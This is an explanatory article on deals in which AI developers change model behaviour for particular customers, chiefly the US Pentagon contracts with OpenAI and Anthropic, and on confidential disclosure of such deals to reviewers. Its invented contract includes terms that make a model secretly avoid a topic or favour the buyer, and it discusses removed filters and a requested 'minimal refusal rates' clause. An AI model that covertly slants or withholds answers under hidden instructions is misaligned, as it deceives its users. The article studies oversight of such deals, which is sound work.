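# Confidential disclosure of AI deployment deals to regulators and other trusted reviewers

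## What are AI deployment deals, and what does confidential disclosure of one involve?

Companies that develop large AI models, such as OpenAI and Anthropic, supply them to ministries, armed forces, businesses and foreign states as well as to the general public. A deployment deal is an agreement between a developer and an outside party, the counterparty, that sets the terms for supplying and using a model. Many of these terms concern only price, hosting or data protection. Some provide for a behaviour modification, a change in what the model does or refuses to do, made for that counterparty through instructions, further training or altered safeguards. The counterparty's version may then behave differently from the model its users know by the same name.

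In confidential disclosure, the parties reveal the deal, or the behaviour modification, to named reviewers who may not make it public. A reviewer is a person or body outside the deal, such as a regulator or a parliamentary committee, whose task is to judge it.

### Deals and ordinary terms of service

Two parties negotiate an AI deployment deal for themselves, and outsiders usually cannot read it. Ordinary terms of service, by contrast, are public and the same for everybody. Anthropic's *Usage Policy*, for example, applies to anyone who submits inputs to its products, whether through the consumer app or a cloud reseller. The company enforces the policy by warning customers, slowing their access or cutting them off.

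Anyone can still learn from the public terms that private exceptions are possible, and roughly on what grounds, without seeing one. Under the same policy, Anthropic may sign contracts with certain government customers that tailor the restrictions to the customer's public mission and legal powers, if Anthropic judges the remaining restrictions and safeguards adequate.

Some arrangements fall between ordinary terms and deals. Anthropic runs programmes in which cybersecurity and life-science customers apply for adjusted safeguards. OpenAI's *Changelog* (2026) lists two access tiers, Daybreak Blue and Daybreak Red, that opened in August 2026 for approved defenders of computer systems. These schemes resemble ordinary terms because the companies advertise them and open them to a class of customers. But once a developer agrees on special conditions with a particular customer, the arrangement is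 a deal in the sense used here.

### Four ways a deal can change behaviour

The easiest way is to give the model a hidden instruction. A system prompt is text placed before the user's conversation that the model treats as standing instructions, and users usually never see it. OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025), the company's published account of how its models should behave, ranks instructions by authority. From highest to lowest, the levels are "root" rules, which no message can override; "system" rules, which only OpenAI can set; instructions from developers (here, businesses that build on the model); instructions from users; and guidelines, which context can override even without an explicit instruction. Instructions can be secret at the system and developer levels. A business may not know that OpenAI has inserted a system message, or what it contains, and the business's customers may not know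 about either that message or the business's own instructions.

Anthropic's *Claude's Constitution*, the equivalent document for the company's Claude models, gives the harmless example of an airline that tells its customer-service assistant not to discuss current weather conditions. Claude should comply because the instruction has a plausible business reason. By default, Claude should also be willing to tell users what it cannot help with, even if it cannot say why, so a user can learn that a topic is off limits without learning who restricted it.

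Further training alters the model's weights, the numbers that determine its output, so the new behaviour persists whatever the system prompt contains. Developers already shape a model's conduct in a stage called post-training, using examples and ratings of good and bad answers, and they can repeat that stage for one customer. Breunig (2026), in *We're Talking About Terms of Use, But the Issue is Embedded Judgment*, distinguishes rules about use from the judgement that training builds into a model, and considers it a safe bet that many militaries will insist on influencing and auditing the post-training of the variants they buy. This is a commentator's forecast, not evidence of a signed contract. Anthropic does already build separate variants, however, and acknowledges that some of its models for specialised uses do not fully fit its constitution.

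A developer can also change the safeguards around the model without changing its weights or prompt. These safeguards include filters that block some requests and answers, and systems that monitor for misuse. Under a deal, the developer can switch off a filter that applies to other customers, or add one that applies to nobody else. Two customers can then send the same request to the same model and only one of them gets an answer.

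Exemptions from the usage policy change what the counterparty may ask of the model and leave the model itself unchanged. Anthropic's *Exceptions to our Usage Policy* (2026) lists foreign intelligence analysis as a use the company may allow for "carefully selected government entities", while its bans on disinformation campaigns, weapons design, censorship, domestic surveillance and malicious cyber operations stay in force. An earlier announcement, Anthropic's *Expanding access to Claude for government*, mentioned combating human trafficking and detecting covert influence or sabotage campaigns. As of March 2026, the exceptions covered only models at AI Safety Level 2, a tier in Anthropic's scale of model risk. In deciding whom to exempt, the company considers whether the model suits the task, the agency's legal powers, the safeguards in place, the agency's willingness to stay in dialogue, and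 how much independent and democratic oversight the agency faces. Anthropic assesses that oversight itself, and the exceptions page names no outside body that checks the assessment.

Buyers press for exemptions too. Semafor's *Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth jabs Anthropic over safety policies* quotes a Pentagon policy that calls for models "free from usage policy constraints that may limit lawful military applications". But an exemption alone may not satisfy a buyer, because the unchanged model can still refuse requests that the contract now permits.

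A draft clause from the General Services Administration (GSA), which handles purchasing for much of the US federal government, has this difficulty. GSA's *Basic Safeguarding of Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2026) prohibits an AI system from refusing government requests on the basis of the supplier's "discretionary policies", but does not require the supplier to retrain the model or alter its weights. A supplier could presumably comply by waiving its usage rules, lifting filters and rewriting system prompts. At least some refusals that come from training would remain.

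### An invented contract

In an invented contract that later sections reuse, a ministry buys a version of an AI assistant for its staff on three special terms.

- Term A lowers the model's refusal rate on weapons analysis from 30% to 10%. A refusal rate is the share of a given set of requests that a model declines. If the parties agree on 1,000 test requests, the standard model refuses 300 of them and the ministry's version refuses 100.
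- Term B makes the model avoid a border dispute in which the ministry's state is involved.
- Term C makes the model favour the ministry in rare situations. It sits in a side letter, a separate agreement that changes a contract's effect and may be missing from the copy a reviewer sees.

Each term requires different work from the developer. An exemption would not be enough for Term A, because the staff would have permission to ask about weapons but would still get 300 refusals. The developer would have to lift a filter, retrain the model, or tell it in the system prompt that its users are authorised analysts, and would probably need some combination of these. One line in a system prompt could deliver Term B or Term C. For Term C, however, training would conceal the behaviour better, because anyone who obtained the prompt could read the line.

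The terms also differ in how suspect they are. Term A may have a good purpose, since a model that refuses three in ten questions about weapons is a poor tool for, say, arms-control inspectors. Term B is harder to judge without knowing who will read the answers. It is difficult to think of a public purpose for Term C.

### Why a published specification may not reveal any of this

A model specification is a developer's published statement of how its models should behave. OpenAI's *Model Spec* and Anthropic's constitution are the best-known examples. The ministry's three terms mostly would not stand out as breaches of such a document.

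Anthropic wrote its constitution for "mainline, general-access" models, so it could exclude a version built for one ministry. Reason magazine, citing a report in The Verge that Claude's government models have looser guardrails, points out that the public has not seen those models' modified constitutions. OpenAI's specification is broader in one respect, because its red-line principles cover every deployment. They include that OpenAI's models should never facilitate mass surveillance or war crimes. OpenAI also promises to be open about significant adaptations of behaviour, for example through system messages or because of local law, but only in products it sells directly to consumers, such as ChatGPT. It encourages businesses that build on its models to do the same but does not require it.

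Specifications also permit a lot of customisation in advance. OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) describes truthfulness and objectivity as defaults that explicit instructions can override, but promises that the company will never use system messages to intentionally compromise objectivity in first-party products like ChatGPT. A secret system message carrying Term B or Term C in ChatGPT would seem to break that promise, but the promise does not apply to the ministry's privately purchased version.

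OpenAI says that its specification covers the model, not the entire product, and leaves out some internal policy distinctions. Filters, monitoring and enforcement belong to the product, so removing a filter under Term A need not contradict the specification. An exemption falls under the usage policy. Anthropic supplements its constitution with narrower guidelines, some of which it uses mainly in training and does not publish broadly, though it intends the guidelines to be consistent with the constitution.

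An outsider who catches a model departing from its specification has only weak evidence of a deal, because models also do this without one. OpenAI acknowledges that its production models do not yet fully match their specification, which it usually writes to be up to three months ahead of their current behaviour. *SpecEval* (2025), a study of how well models adhere to their specifications, describes an April 2025 update to OpenAI's GPT-4o that made the model excessively flattering, which the specification prohibited. OpenAI's explanation pointed to training on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, with no counterparty involved. Somebody who noticed a model dodging questions about a border would first have to rule out such accidents. They would also need the right edition of the specification, which OpenAI revised again in August 2026, according to its *Model Release Notes* (2026).

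A specification is still useful to a reviewer. OpenAI argues that a public target for model behavior helps people tell a bug from a feature. A reviewer who also has the contract can identify which features one customer ordered.

### Four questions about a disclosure

How useful a confidential disclosure is depends on who sees the deal, what they see of it, when they see it, and what they may do about it. The statement "the regulator has seen the contract" leaves out most of these details.

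GSA's draft clause settles all four questions. The recipient is the contracting officer who places the order. Within thirty days after the award, or sooner if the officer asks, the supplier must disclose every AI system it uses for the contract and whether it has modified or configured the system to satisfy a commercial framework or one from outside the US federal government. The supplier must also give thirty days' notice before a planned material change in these matters, and report any service change that materially weakens relevant safety guardrails within seven days of identifying it. The government may run its own automated tests on the deployed system at any time and suspend use until the supplier fixes a problem. It may not disclose the supplier's confidential documents unless the law requires it, and the supplier must treat any model customised for the government as the government's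 confidential information. The clause gives the public no right to either side's confidential information.

A reviewer may see anything from a one-line notice to the model itself. In the invented case, a notice that the ministry has bought "a customised assistant" reveals none of the three terms. The main contract reveals Terms A and B, but only the side letter reveals Term C. The reviewer can measure whether the refusal rate has fallen to 10% rather than 2% only with access to the model.

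Objections are easier to act on when reviewers raise them early. Before signing, the parties can strike out a term with little loss. Between signing and deployment, they have to amend a contract, but nobody relies on the model yet. After deployment, the ministry's staff depend on the model for their work, and a reviewer who objects to Term B is asking the ministry to take a working tool out of service.

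A reviewer can have up to four powers: advising, blocking, punishing and publishing. If it can only advise, the parties still make the decision. Blocking works best early, and after deployment the reviewer can only suspend use of the system. Punishment comes after the fact, though the prospect of it may deter misconduct. Publishing is compatible with confidential disclosure, since a reviewer can have the right to release a summary, or just the fact that it objected, while keeping the contract secret.

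### Who the reviewers are

A regulator applies rules to a whole market, so it can compare one developer's deals with another's. Some regulators get their information through a filing registry, an official system in which providers file information about an algorithm or model. The authorities may publish part of the registry.

A buying agency has a cruder power, which is to refuse to pay. But an agency that buys for itself is a party to the deal, so it cannot also review it as an outsider. An agency acts as a reviewer only when it buys on behalf of another body, or when it learns what a supplier has done to the model for someone else, as the contracting officer would under GSA's draft.

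Legislators control budgets and can change the law, but they have little time for any single contract. Courts can order a party to produce documents and obey a ruling, but only if somebody sues, and people rarely sue over a contract they don't know about. An ombudsperson is an official who examines complaints or secret conduct on behalf of people who cannot see the evidence, but who can often only recommend action. Private auditors may have the technical skill that public bodies lack, but they need a client to hire them, and that client may be the developer.

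If a deal involves state secrets, any of these people may have to be a cleared reviewer, meaning someone the state has officially permitted to see classified information. So if the weapons work under Term A is classified, the government whose ministry bought the model also helps decide who may examine the purchase.

This is why capture is the main worry about confidential disclosure. A captured reviewer serves the interests of the parties it reviews instead of the public's. Later sections explain how this happens. Reviewers who work in the open can also be captured, but journalists, rival companies and voters can compare their decisions with the facts. When a deal is confidential, these outsiders see at most the verdict. If a reviewer reads the side letter, finds Term C acceptable and announces that the ministry's contract raises no concerns, outsiders cannot distinguish that announcement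 from one by a reviewer who searched hard and found nothing wrong.

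## What has become known about deals that change how a model behaves?

The best-documented examples are contracts between AI developers and the US Department of Defense, which the Trump administration calls the Department of War. The public knows about them from press announcements, a few clauses that OpenAI published, court rulings, and partly redacted documents that journalists obtained by suing. This material contains much more about what the Pentagon may do with a model than about what the model will refuse to do.

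### The prototype contracts of 2025

In July 2025 the Pentagon signed contracts worth up to $200 million each with Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI to prototype AI tools for the armed forces. According to The Intercept's *AI Giants Work Hand-in-Hand With the Pentagon, Contracts Reveal*, the intended applications ranged from logistics to "warfighting", and the official announcements gave few details.

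The $200 million was a ceiling. In *OpenAI contract with U.S. Cyber Command went unnoticed*, Poulson found that the Pentagon had committed only $2 million to OpenAI's contract, which he dates to mid-June. He explains that outsiders had trouble following the money because OpenAI and Anthropic had received "other transaction agreements", which fall outside the main federal purchasing rules and don't appear on USASpending.gov, the government's public spending site. Another database did list them, but in late February 2026 its website began redirecting visitors to a site that requires an account. Poulson's main example is a $3.5 million contract under which OpenAI provided "AI platform training" to US Cyber Command, the military's cyberwarfare branch. He found almost no public discussion of it. Nothing suggests that this contract changed a model's behaviour, but it shows that a deal can be listed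 in a government database and still get little public attention.

*A Tale of Three Contracts*, by the commentator thezvi, gives the fullest public account of Anthropic's contract. It draws on public and private sources, but thezvi had not seen the contract's wording. By this account, Anthropic built a model called Claude Gov for classified networks and customised it for national security work. Claude Gov handled classified material better than the ordinary Claude but still refused some requests. Separate programs called classifiers screened requests and could block them or flag them for later analysis, and Anthropic's engineers could monitor queries. The contract prohibited mass domestic surveillance and the use of autonomous weapons without a human in the chain of decisions that leads to a killing. Thezvi could not establish whether the contract guaranteed the engineers' access or the Pentagon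 simply tolerated it.

### The break with Anthropic

In a January 2026 strategy memo, the Pentagon pushed for "any lawful use" language in AI contracts, according to the blog longform.social. In the same memo, it demanded models free from usage policy constraints, a passage Semafor had quoted.

Anthropic and the Pentagon were then negotiating a new contract. Vincent (2026) reports in *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October* that the company insisted on terms barring its models from certain uses connected with mass surveillance of US citizens and fully autonomous lethal weapons. The Pentagon replied that defence software must be available for "all lawful purposes". The dispute was about which uses to permit, so in principle the two sides could have settled it without changing the model.

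Even basic facts about the negotiation are uncertain. The Intercept says the contract Anthropic refused would have allowed its technology onto classified military networks. But thezvi says Claude Gov was already running there under the 2025 contract, and that no other large language model had yet run there.

On 27 February 2026 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth announced that he was designating Anthropic a supply chain risk, a label the government normally reserves for firms with ties to foreign adversaries. OpenAI signed its own agreement for classified networks the same day. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, called the deal "definitely rushed".

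### What OpenAI published about its own deal

OpenAI published parts of its contract with the Pentagon one day after signing it, in *Our agreement with the Department of War* (2026). The main clause lets the Pentagon use the system "for all lawful purposes", the wording at the centre of the dispute with Anthropic. Other clauses restrict particular uses.

Under the weapons clause, the Pentagon will not use the system to independently direct autonomous weapons wherever "law, regulation, or Department policy requires human control". The Pentagon writes its own policy, so it partly controls how strong this limit is. OpenAI says the contract refers to the relevant laws and policies as they stood at signing, so later changes would not loosen the limit. The excerpt dates one of these policies, a 2023 directive that requires testing of autonomous weapons, but the phrase about human control has no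 date. OpenAI also argues that the deployment makes fully autonomous weapons impossible in practice, because the model runs only in the cloud and such weapons would need it on the device.

On surveillance, the first version ruled out "unconstrained monitoring" of Americans' private information. Critics called this vague, and on 2 March OpenAI announced additional language. The new text bars the Pentagon from intentionally using the system for domestic surveillance of US persons, including tracking people through personal data bought from commercial sources. The words "intentionally" and "deliberate" still leave room for argument about information on Americans that the military picks up while looking for something else. OpenAI also reported an assurance that the Pentagon's intelligence agencies, such as the National Security Agency (NSA), would not use its services without a new agreement,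 but that assurance does not appear in the clauses it quoted.

All of the quoted clauses are about how the model is used. On the model's behaviour, OpenAI gives its own description instead of quoting the contract. It says that it keeps full control of its "safety stack" (the filters, monitoring and other protections around the model), that it is not supplying "guardrails off" models, and that cleared OpenAI engineers and researchers will stay involved. It is unclear from this description whether the contract guarantees these protections or whether OpenAI could give them up in a later amendment. When The Intercept asked for specific contract language, a company spokesperson sent links to Altman's earlier public statements.

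OpenAI claimed that its agreement had more guardrails than any previous one for classified use, including Anthropic's. It also claimed that other developers had reduced their guardrails and relied mainly on usage policies. If the claim about other developers refers to Anthropic, it conflicts with thezvi's description of Claude Gov as having refusals, classifiers and engineers on hand. OpenAI qualified its comparison with "based on what we know", and it presumably had not read Anthropic's contract.

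The Pentagon then expanded its group of suppliers. On 1 May 2026 it announced deals for classified networks with Google, Microsoft, Amazon Web Services, Nvidia, OpenAI, Reflection and SpaceX, but not Anthropic (Associated Press, *Pentagon inks AI deals with Google, Microsoft, AWS, Nvidia, OpenAI, SpaceX*, 2026). The Pentagon described the purpose only in general terms, as helping troops make decisions in complex environments.

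### What the Anthropic lawsuits revealed, and where they stand

Hegseth issued the formal designation on 3 March under two statutes, and Anthropic challenged it in two courts. One covers the risk that an "adversary" will compromise a national security system. The other statute, the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act (FASCSA), covers the risk that "any person" will sabotage or otherwise manipulate a product. Mondaq's *D.C. Circuit Upholds Exclusion Of Anthropic From DOW Supply Chain Under FASCSA* attributes the split outcome to this difference in wording.

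On 27 August Judge Rita Lin, in California, struck down the designation under the first statute and found that the government had retaliated against Anthropic for speaking publicly. According to FedScoop's *Anthropic faces different government responses as Pentagon battle continues* (2026), she doubted that the security concerns were sincere partly because the government was itself using Mythos, an Anthropic model with strong cybersecurity skills. On 25 September the D.C. Circuit, a federal appeals court in Washington, upheld the FASCSA designation by two votes to one. The majority held that this statute does not require the government to show malicious intent, and the dissenting judge disagreed.

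The appeals ruling also gave the public rare evidence of how a government model behaves. The law firm Steptoe's *D.C. Circuit Clarifies Scope Of Department Of War’s Exclusion Authority Under FASCSA* (2026) says the court relied on evidence that Claude had refused to answer questions from researchers at one agency, and on Anthropic's objection that a possible military operation would violate its terms of use. The Pentagon argued that a refusal during an operation could lead to deaths. *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026), by the law firm Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer, adds that Anthropic later resolved the refusals.

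That last detail may be the clearest sign in any of these cases that a developer actually changed a model's behaviour for a government customer. But neither law firm explains what the researchers asked or how Anthropic fixed the problem. The fix could have been anything from a line in a system prompt to another round of training.

The court's reasoning could also affect future deals. The government had dropped its claim that Anthropic could manipulate Claude Gov after delivery, but the majority thought it was enough that Anthropic had trained the model and that its training could constrain military operations. On this view, refusals that come from training can count against a supplier that no longer has access to its product, so a developer that wants to keep its military customers has a strong reason to train a more compliant version. MeriTalk's *Former National Security Officials Warn Anthropic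 Ruling Threatens Federal AI Procurement* describes a brief of 20 October in which seventeen former officials argued that no company can keep a promise to develop AI safely if any safeguard the Pentagon dislikes may lead to a designation.

On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit to rehear the case, and the government opposed the request on 18 November (Foretek, 2026, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*). Such petitions usually fail, but Morse expects the full court to take this one because it has reversed rulings in favour of the executive in three major cases since 2018 (Morse, 2026, *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*). Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer also thinks the chances are better than usual because of the dissent and the conflicting decision in California.

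Meanwhile, the Pentagon can keep excluding Anthropic under FASCSA. Emil Michael, its head of research and engineering, said in September that about 90% of the work on classified systems had moved to other suppliers and that the rest would follow by the end of the month. On 20 November he told CNBC that Anthropic was still "definitely" a supply chain risk, according to Freedom Bunker's *Definitely” A Supply Chain Risk* (2026).

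### The "minimal refusal rates" clause

The only contract language about model refusals to become public was released under the Freedom of Information Act, which lets people request records from federal agencies and sue for them. The Intercept sued with help from Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology and obtained more than 400 pages, many of them heavily redacted. The pages cover the four 2025 contracts and later amendments. The only contract for a classified deployment among them is OpenAI's. When The Intercept published its findings in September 2026, it was still waiting for the other companies' equivalents.

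Much of the text shared by all four contracts concerns cooperation. The Pentagon could give the developers test datasets and briefings on military missions, and the developers would comment on the Pentagon's AI strategy and forecast the risks of their own future models. The contracts describe future "iterative refinement" of models for intelligence analysis, cybersecurity and autonomous systems, so the parties expected from the start to adapt the technology to military needs. Heidy Khlaaf, chief scientist at the AI Now Institute and a former OpenAI engineer, told The Intercept that relying on companies to report the risks of their own products creates a conflict of interest.

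The Intercept's *The Pentagon Asked OpenAI for Artificial Intelligence Designed to Rarely Say No* describes an updated version of OpenAI's 2025 contract, numbered P00003. OpenAI's deliverables include testing, evaluating and refining "OpenAI Mission Models", defined as models that "are designed for national security use cases and have minimal refusal rates". This resembles Term A of the invented contract, the lower refusal rate on weapons analysis, but the released text contains no figure and does not specify what kinds of request the models should stop refusing.

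OpenAI and the Pentagon both deny that the clause is in force. OpenAI spokesperson Nate Evans said the document seemed to be an early draft from the Pentagon, that OpenAI had rejected the language, and that the Pentagon had agreed to remove it. He said OpenAI had "never agreed" to contract language requiring minimal refusal rates. A Pentagon spokesperson said the phrase "does not appear in any active Department of War contract with OpenAI".

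When The Intercept asked whether the document was the final agreement, the Justice Department attorney who represented the Pentagon in the lawsuit first confirmed that it was the signed version. Hours later, after The Intercept had contacted OpenAI, the attorney withdrew the confirmation and said that the Pentagon needed more time to investigate. A Pentagon official, Trevor Tiedeman, then suggested that the document might be a draft. He promised a full account of how it had passed through the Pentagon's checks, but later stopped answering. Days later, the attorney said that the document "was not the final version" and that the correct one would follow, but gave no date.

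There is some evidence that OpenAI signed the clause. The Intercept asked only for final contracts and told the Pentagon to leave out drafts, and none of the released papers is marked as a draft. Another document, which both sides signed on 6 February 2026, indicates that OpenAI agreed that day to the contents of an expanded P00003. But if several drafts had the same number, the signature could belong to a later draft without the clause. An agency processing hundreds of pages could easily release the wrong one. The Intercept found the request in two documents, and OpenAI and the Pentagon say that both were drafts. But both have an obvious interest in denying the clause, and neither gave The Intercept the correct version, which would have settled the matter.

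The denials also differ in scope. Evans rules out any agreement to such language, past or present. The Pentagon's statement covers one phrase in active contracts, so it would be true even if an older contract had contained the phrase or a current one used different words to the same effect.

It seems safe to conclude that the Pentagon asked for a model that rarely refuses, because OpenAI itself says the Pentagon proposed the clause. Nobody has shown that OpenAI accepted the clause, or built or delivered such a model. Khlaaf thinks that minimal refusal probably means "little or no safeguards on the model". That is possible, but filters can still block requests before they reach a model that rarely refuses, and OpenAI says it runs such filters for the Pentagon.

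The contract of 27 February has the same heading about the testing and refinement of OpenAI Mission Models, but the government redacted all of the text underneath. So the classified agreement seems to have kept the category, but the public doesn't know how it is defined there. The government also redacted an entire section called "System Oversight", which might show whether the contract supports OpenAI's claims about its safety stack. The documents The Intercept received on Google and xAI contain no such section, but this is weak evidence of a difference because their classified agreements are missing.

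### What Anthropic has acknowledged itself

Anthropic has voluntarily disclosed more than its rivals about its grounds for making exceptions. Readers can learn from its usage policy, exceptions page and constitution that a version like Claude Gov may behave differently, but not how it differs or which agency has which exemption.

The fragmentary accounts of Claude Gov are consistent with one another. Reason's article cited a report that Anthropic's government models have looser guardrails, thezvi describes a model that handles classified material better but still refuses some requests, and the appeals court had evidence of refusals. Together, these accounts suggest that Claude Gov refuses less than the public Claude in some areas but still has limits. It is not known how much less it refuses, or whether the difference comes mainly from training or from the safeguards around the model.

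Accounts of what Anthropic prohibits are harder to reconcile. Most reports on the dispute mention two limits, on mass surveillance and on fully autonomous weapons. In his CNBC interview, Michael complained that Anthropic's terms forbid battlefield management and weapons development. He may have been exaggerating, but part of his complaint fits Anthropic's published rules. Under its exceptions page, the ban on weapons design still applies to the customers it exempts. Only someone who has read the 2025 contract could say whether those rules applied to the Pentagon or the contract replaced them.

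### Who could have checked the terms

The table shows how long the public waited for each piece of information.

| Deal | What the public learned | From whom | Delay after signing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Four prototype contracts, July 2025 | That they existed, and their general purpose | Official announcements | Short |
| The same contracts | Shared terms on information exchange, model refinement and risk forecasts | The Intercept, through its lawsuit | About 14 months |
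| Anthropic's 2025 contract | Limits on surveillance and autonomous weapons | Reports on the dispute, and thezvi | About 7 months |
| Claude's use at one agency | The model refused researchers' questions; Anthropic later resolved this | The D.C. Circuit, as described by Steptoe and Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer | Unclear |
| OpenAI's updated contract, P00003, February 2026 | The Pentagon asked for "minimal refusal rates"; whether OpenAI agreed is in dispute | The Intercept, through its lawsuit | About 7 months |
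| OpenAI's classified agreement, 27 February 2026 | Selected clauses on use | OpenAI | 1 day, or 3 days for the added language |
| The same agreement | That it has sections on Mission Models and system oversight, both fully redacted | The Intercept, through its lawsuit | Over 6 months |
| Deals for classified networks with seven companies, announced 1 May 2026 | The companies' names and a general purpose | The Pentagon, as reported by Associated Press | Unclear |
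| Anthropic's exceptions for government customers | The kinds of use it may allow | Anthropic | No signing date to count from |

Information that suited one of the parties came out within days, but information about refusals came out only through lawsuits. In Anthropic's case, it came out because the relationship had broken down. A developer and a ministry that are content with their contract have no reason to sue, so no judge reads it. The public record is therefore probably skewed towards deals that went wrong.

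None of these accounts mentions anyone outside the two parties who read the terms before signing. The Pentagon's purchasing officials and the developers' lawyers knew them. OpenAI's cleared engineers can watch the deployed system from the inside, which could be a real check on uses that OpenAI opposes, but not on terms it has accepted. The Pentagon also planned a working group on emerging AI capabilities and privacy, but by OpenAI's description its members would be leaders from the sellers (the AI developers and cloud providers) and the buyer (the Pentagon).

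Developers may not know what happens to their models after delivery. Bloomberg News asked Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, whether the military had used his company's tools in an airstrike that killed 120 Iranian schoolchildren on the first day of the Iran war. According to The Intercept, he said he did not know.

Congress could have asked to see the contracts, but a committee that does not know about a clause has no particular reason to ask for it. The Brennan Center, a policy institute that has studied the business of military AI, finds that minimal transparency has shielded the technology from meaningful oversight by legislators and the public. Some legislators want a law that would require the Pentagon to notify them.

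In the confusion over P00003, a government lawyer with access to the client's files identified a document as the signed contract, then retracted that within hours. A confidential reviewer who had received the same document might have approved or condemned terms that were never in force. But a cleared reviewer with the power to demand the executed agreement and every amendment could find out in an afternoon whether OpenAI accepted the clause, and could read what the government blacked out under "Mission Models". The reviewer would still have to test those models to find out how often they refuse.

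## Why tell reviewers about a deal but not the public?

Supporters of confidential disclosure would have a trusted outsider routinely inspect contracts like OpenAI's with the Pentagon, without publishing a word of them. Their argument has three premises and a conclusion:

1. Publishing some terms of a deal would do harm.
2. A reviewer can judge those terms without publishing them.
3. The reviewer's judgement can change what the parties do.
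4. Disclosure to a reviewer therefore provides accountability at a lower cost than publication.

Anthropic made a similar point to the National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA), a US agency that advises the president on technology policy. According to NTIA's *Information Flow* (2024), the company wrote that accountability requires "a willingness to share sensitive details with trusted, technically-proficient partners".

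The argument justifies withholding only terms whose publication would do harm. A ministry cannot use it to withhold a whole contract because one annex lists the locations of its servers. The argument also addresses only the harm from disclosure, so even if review does less harm than publication, it could provide less accountability.

### Four reasons for secrecy

The first premise depends on what kind of harm publication would do. The four main possibilities are that it would reveal military secrets, expose trade secrets, help people defeat safeguards, or make the parties less candid with each other.

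Military secrecy is a strong reason to withhold details that an enemy could exploit, such as which units use a model and what data they give it. It can also justify withholding the exact limits on a model's behaviour. If an enemy knew that a targeting assistant refuses to assess strikes near hospitals, it could park its vehicles beside one. But secrecy is a weak reason to hide that a deal exists, since the Pentagon itself announced seven suppliers for its classified networks. An enemy would also learn very little from a phrase like "minimal refusal rates" with no figure or subject attached. The Brennan Center complains that military secrecy in practice also covers basic facts, such as what types of AI system the Pentagon is adopting and how safe and effective they are.

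Trade secrecy protects a developer's method for producing a behaviour better than it protects the behaviour itself. The International Center for Law & Economics, a think tank, warned NTIA that transparency requirements could expose a firm's know-how and have a chilling effect. But developers can often describe a result without giving away the method. *Responsible Reporting for Frontier AI Development* (Kolt, Anderljung and colleagues, 2024) suggests that safety incident reports describe the hazardous use but omit the model's architecture, training methods, computing power and data. Similarly, the invented ministry could announce that its model now refuses 10% of the test requests on weapons without revealing how the developer retrained it.

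Companies disagree about how much a published system prompt would give away. Future of Life Institute's *Indicator System Prompt Transparency* (2025) found that Anthropic and xAI published prompts for their chatbots, while OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta published none for their leading systems. In April 2026 the programmer Willison (2026) called Anthropic the only major lab that publishes the prompts of its chat products, so either xAI had stopped or he does not count it as a major lab. Anthropic's archive goes back to Claude 3, and publishing the prompts has apparently not done the company serious harm. Willison also quotes an instruction from OpenAI's coding tool Codex that forbids mentioning goblins, pigeons and other creatures unless they are clearly relevant, which would be of little use to a rival.

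This evidence is weaker for private deals. Anthropic's published prompts do not apply to its API, the interface businesses use to build on its models, and they omit descriptions of some tools. Unlike a general chatbot prompt, a prompt for one customer might contain that customer's business secrets.

Publishing some details could help people defeat safeguards. The law firm DLA Piper told NTIA that bad actors can manipulate a model more easily when it is more transparent. The AI Futures Project, which forecasts the development of AI, wants developers to publish their prompts but accepts exceptions. Its *Make The Prompt Public* gives the hypothetical example of a specification that tells a model never to mention an obscure paper on making a nuclear bomb ten times cheaper. Publishing that instruction would point readers to the paper.

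Disclosing a missing safeguard poses a different risk. If the ministry's version lacks a filter on weapons questions, people who can only use the public version gain nothing from knowing this, but a spy might conclude that the ministry's passwords are worth stealing. That risk could justify withholding which safeguard is missing, and perhaps the customer's name, but not the fact that the developer grants such exemptions.

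The candour argument is that people may write less down, or test less, if outsiders may read the results. Kolt and colleagues warn that a legal duty to disclose safety tests may deter some developers from testing rigorously. But this argument also counts against telling a reviewer, because a developer may fear a regulator, which can fine it, more than it fears a newspaper. Kolt and colleagues suggest legal "safe harbours", which protect companies from liability arising from what they report. These would address that fear more directly than withholding the information from the public.

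Candour is a good reason to keep drafts confidential. If the "minimal refusal rates" clause was only the Pentagon's proposal, as OpenAI told The Intercept, then OpenAI has had to answer in public for words the Pentagon wrote. But once both parties have signed a term, they are no longer exploring options, so candour gives them little reason to hide it.

A sceptic can accept all of these distinctions and still deny that the first premise holds in practice. The parties decide which terms are too harmful to publish, and they can easily mistake an embarrassing term for a dangerous one. OpenAI quickly published the clauses that helped it answer critics, while the section on system oversight remains redacted. The best reply is that some clauses can be harmless and others dangerous, so selective publication does not prove that the redactions are dishonest. But anyone who gives this reply concedes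 that somebody other than the parties should decide what stays secret. A reviewer therefore needs to judge whether the secrecy is justified, as well as the terms themselves.

### Sorting the parts of a contract

The reasons apply to different parts of a contract. Candour does not appear in the table because it protects negotiations more than signed terms.

| Part of the contract | Reason to withhold it | What the public could usually learn |
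|---|---|---|
| Existence | Military secrecy, if the project itself is covert | That there is a deal |
| Parties | Military secrecy, in the same rare cases | Their names |
| Price | Trade secrets, for unit prices and discounts | The total, or a range |
| Permitted uses | Military secrecy, for particular missions | The categories of use |
| Behaviour modifications | Trade secrets, for training methods; military secrecy, for exact limits | What the model does differently, in general terms |
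| Removed safeguards | Help to attackers, for technical details | What kind of safeguard is missing |
| Operational details | Military secrecy and help to attackers | Little or nothing |

Behaviour modifications are the hardest part to classify. Kolt and colleagues face a similar problem, because a technique for controlling a model can be both a commercial asset and a safety measure. In their sample list for biological risks, developers describe the intended users and deployment strategy to governments alone. Descriptions of the further training that makes a model refuse dangerous tasks go to a wider group, including independent experts and even other developers. By that standard, information about refusals is less sensitive than information about customers. The Pentagon has done the opposite, announcing its suppliers and redacting the section on models with special behaviour.

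In the invented contract, only Term A, which lowers the refusal rate on weapons analysis, gives the ministry much reason for secrecy. The ministry could still publish that its model answers more questions about weapons. It could probably also publish the drop in refusals from 30% to 10%, because a percentage doesn't reveal which requests succeed. But the 1,000 test requests, together with their results, would show an enemy what the ministry's analysts want to know and where their tool fails.

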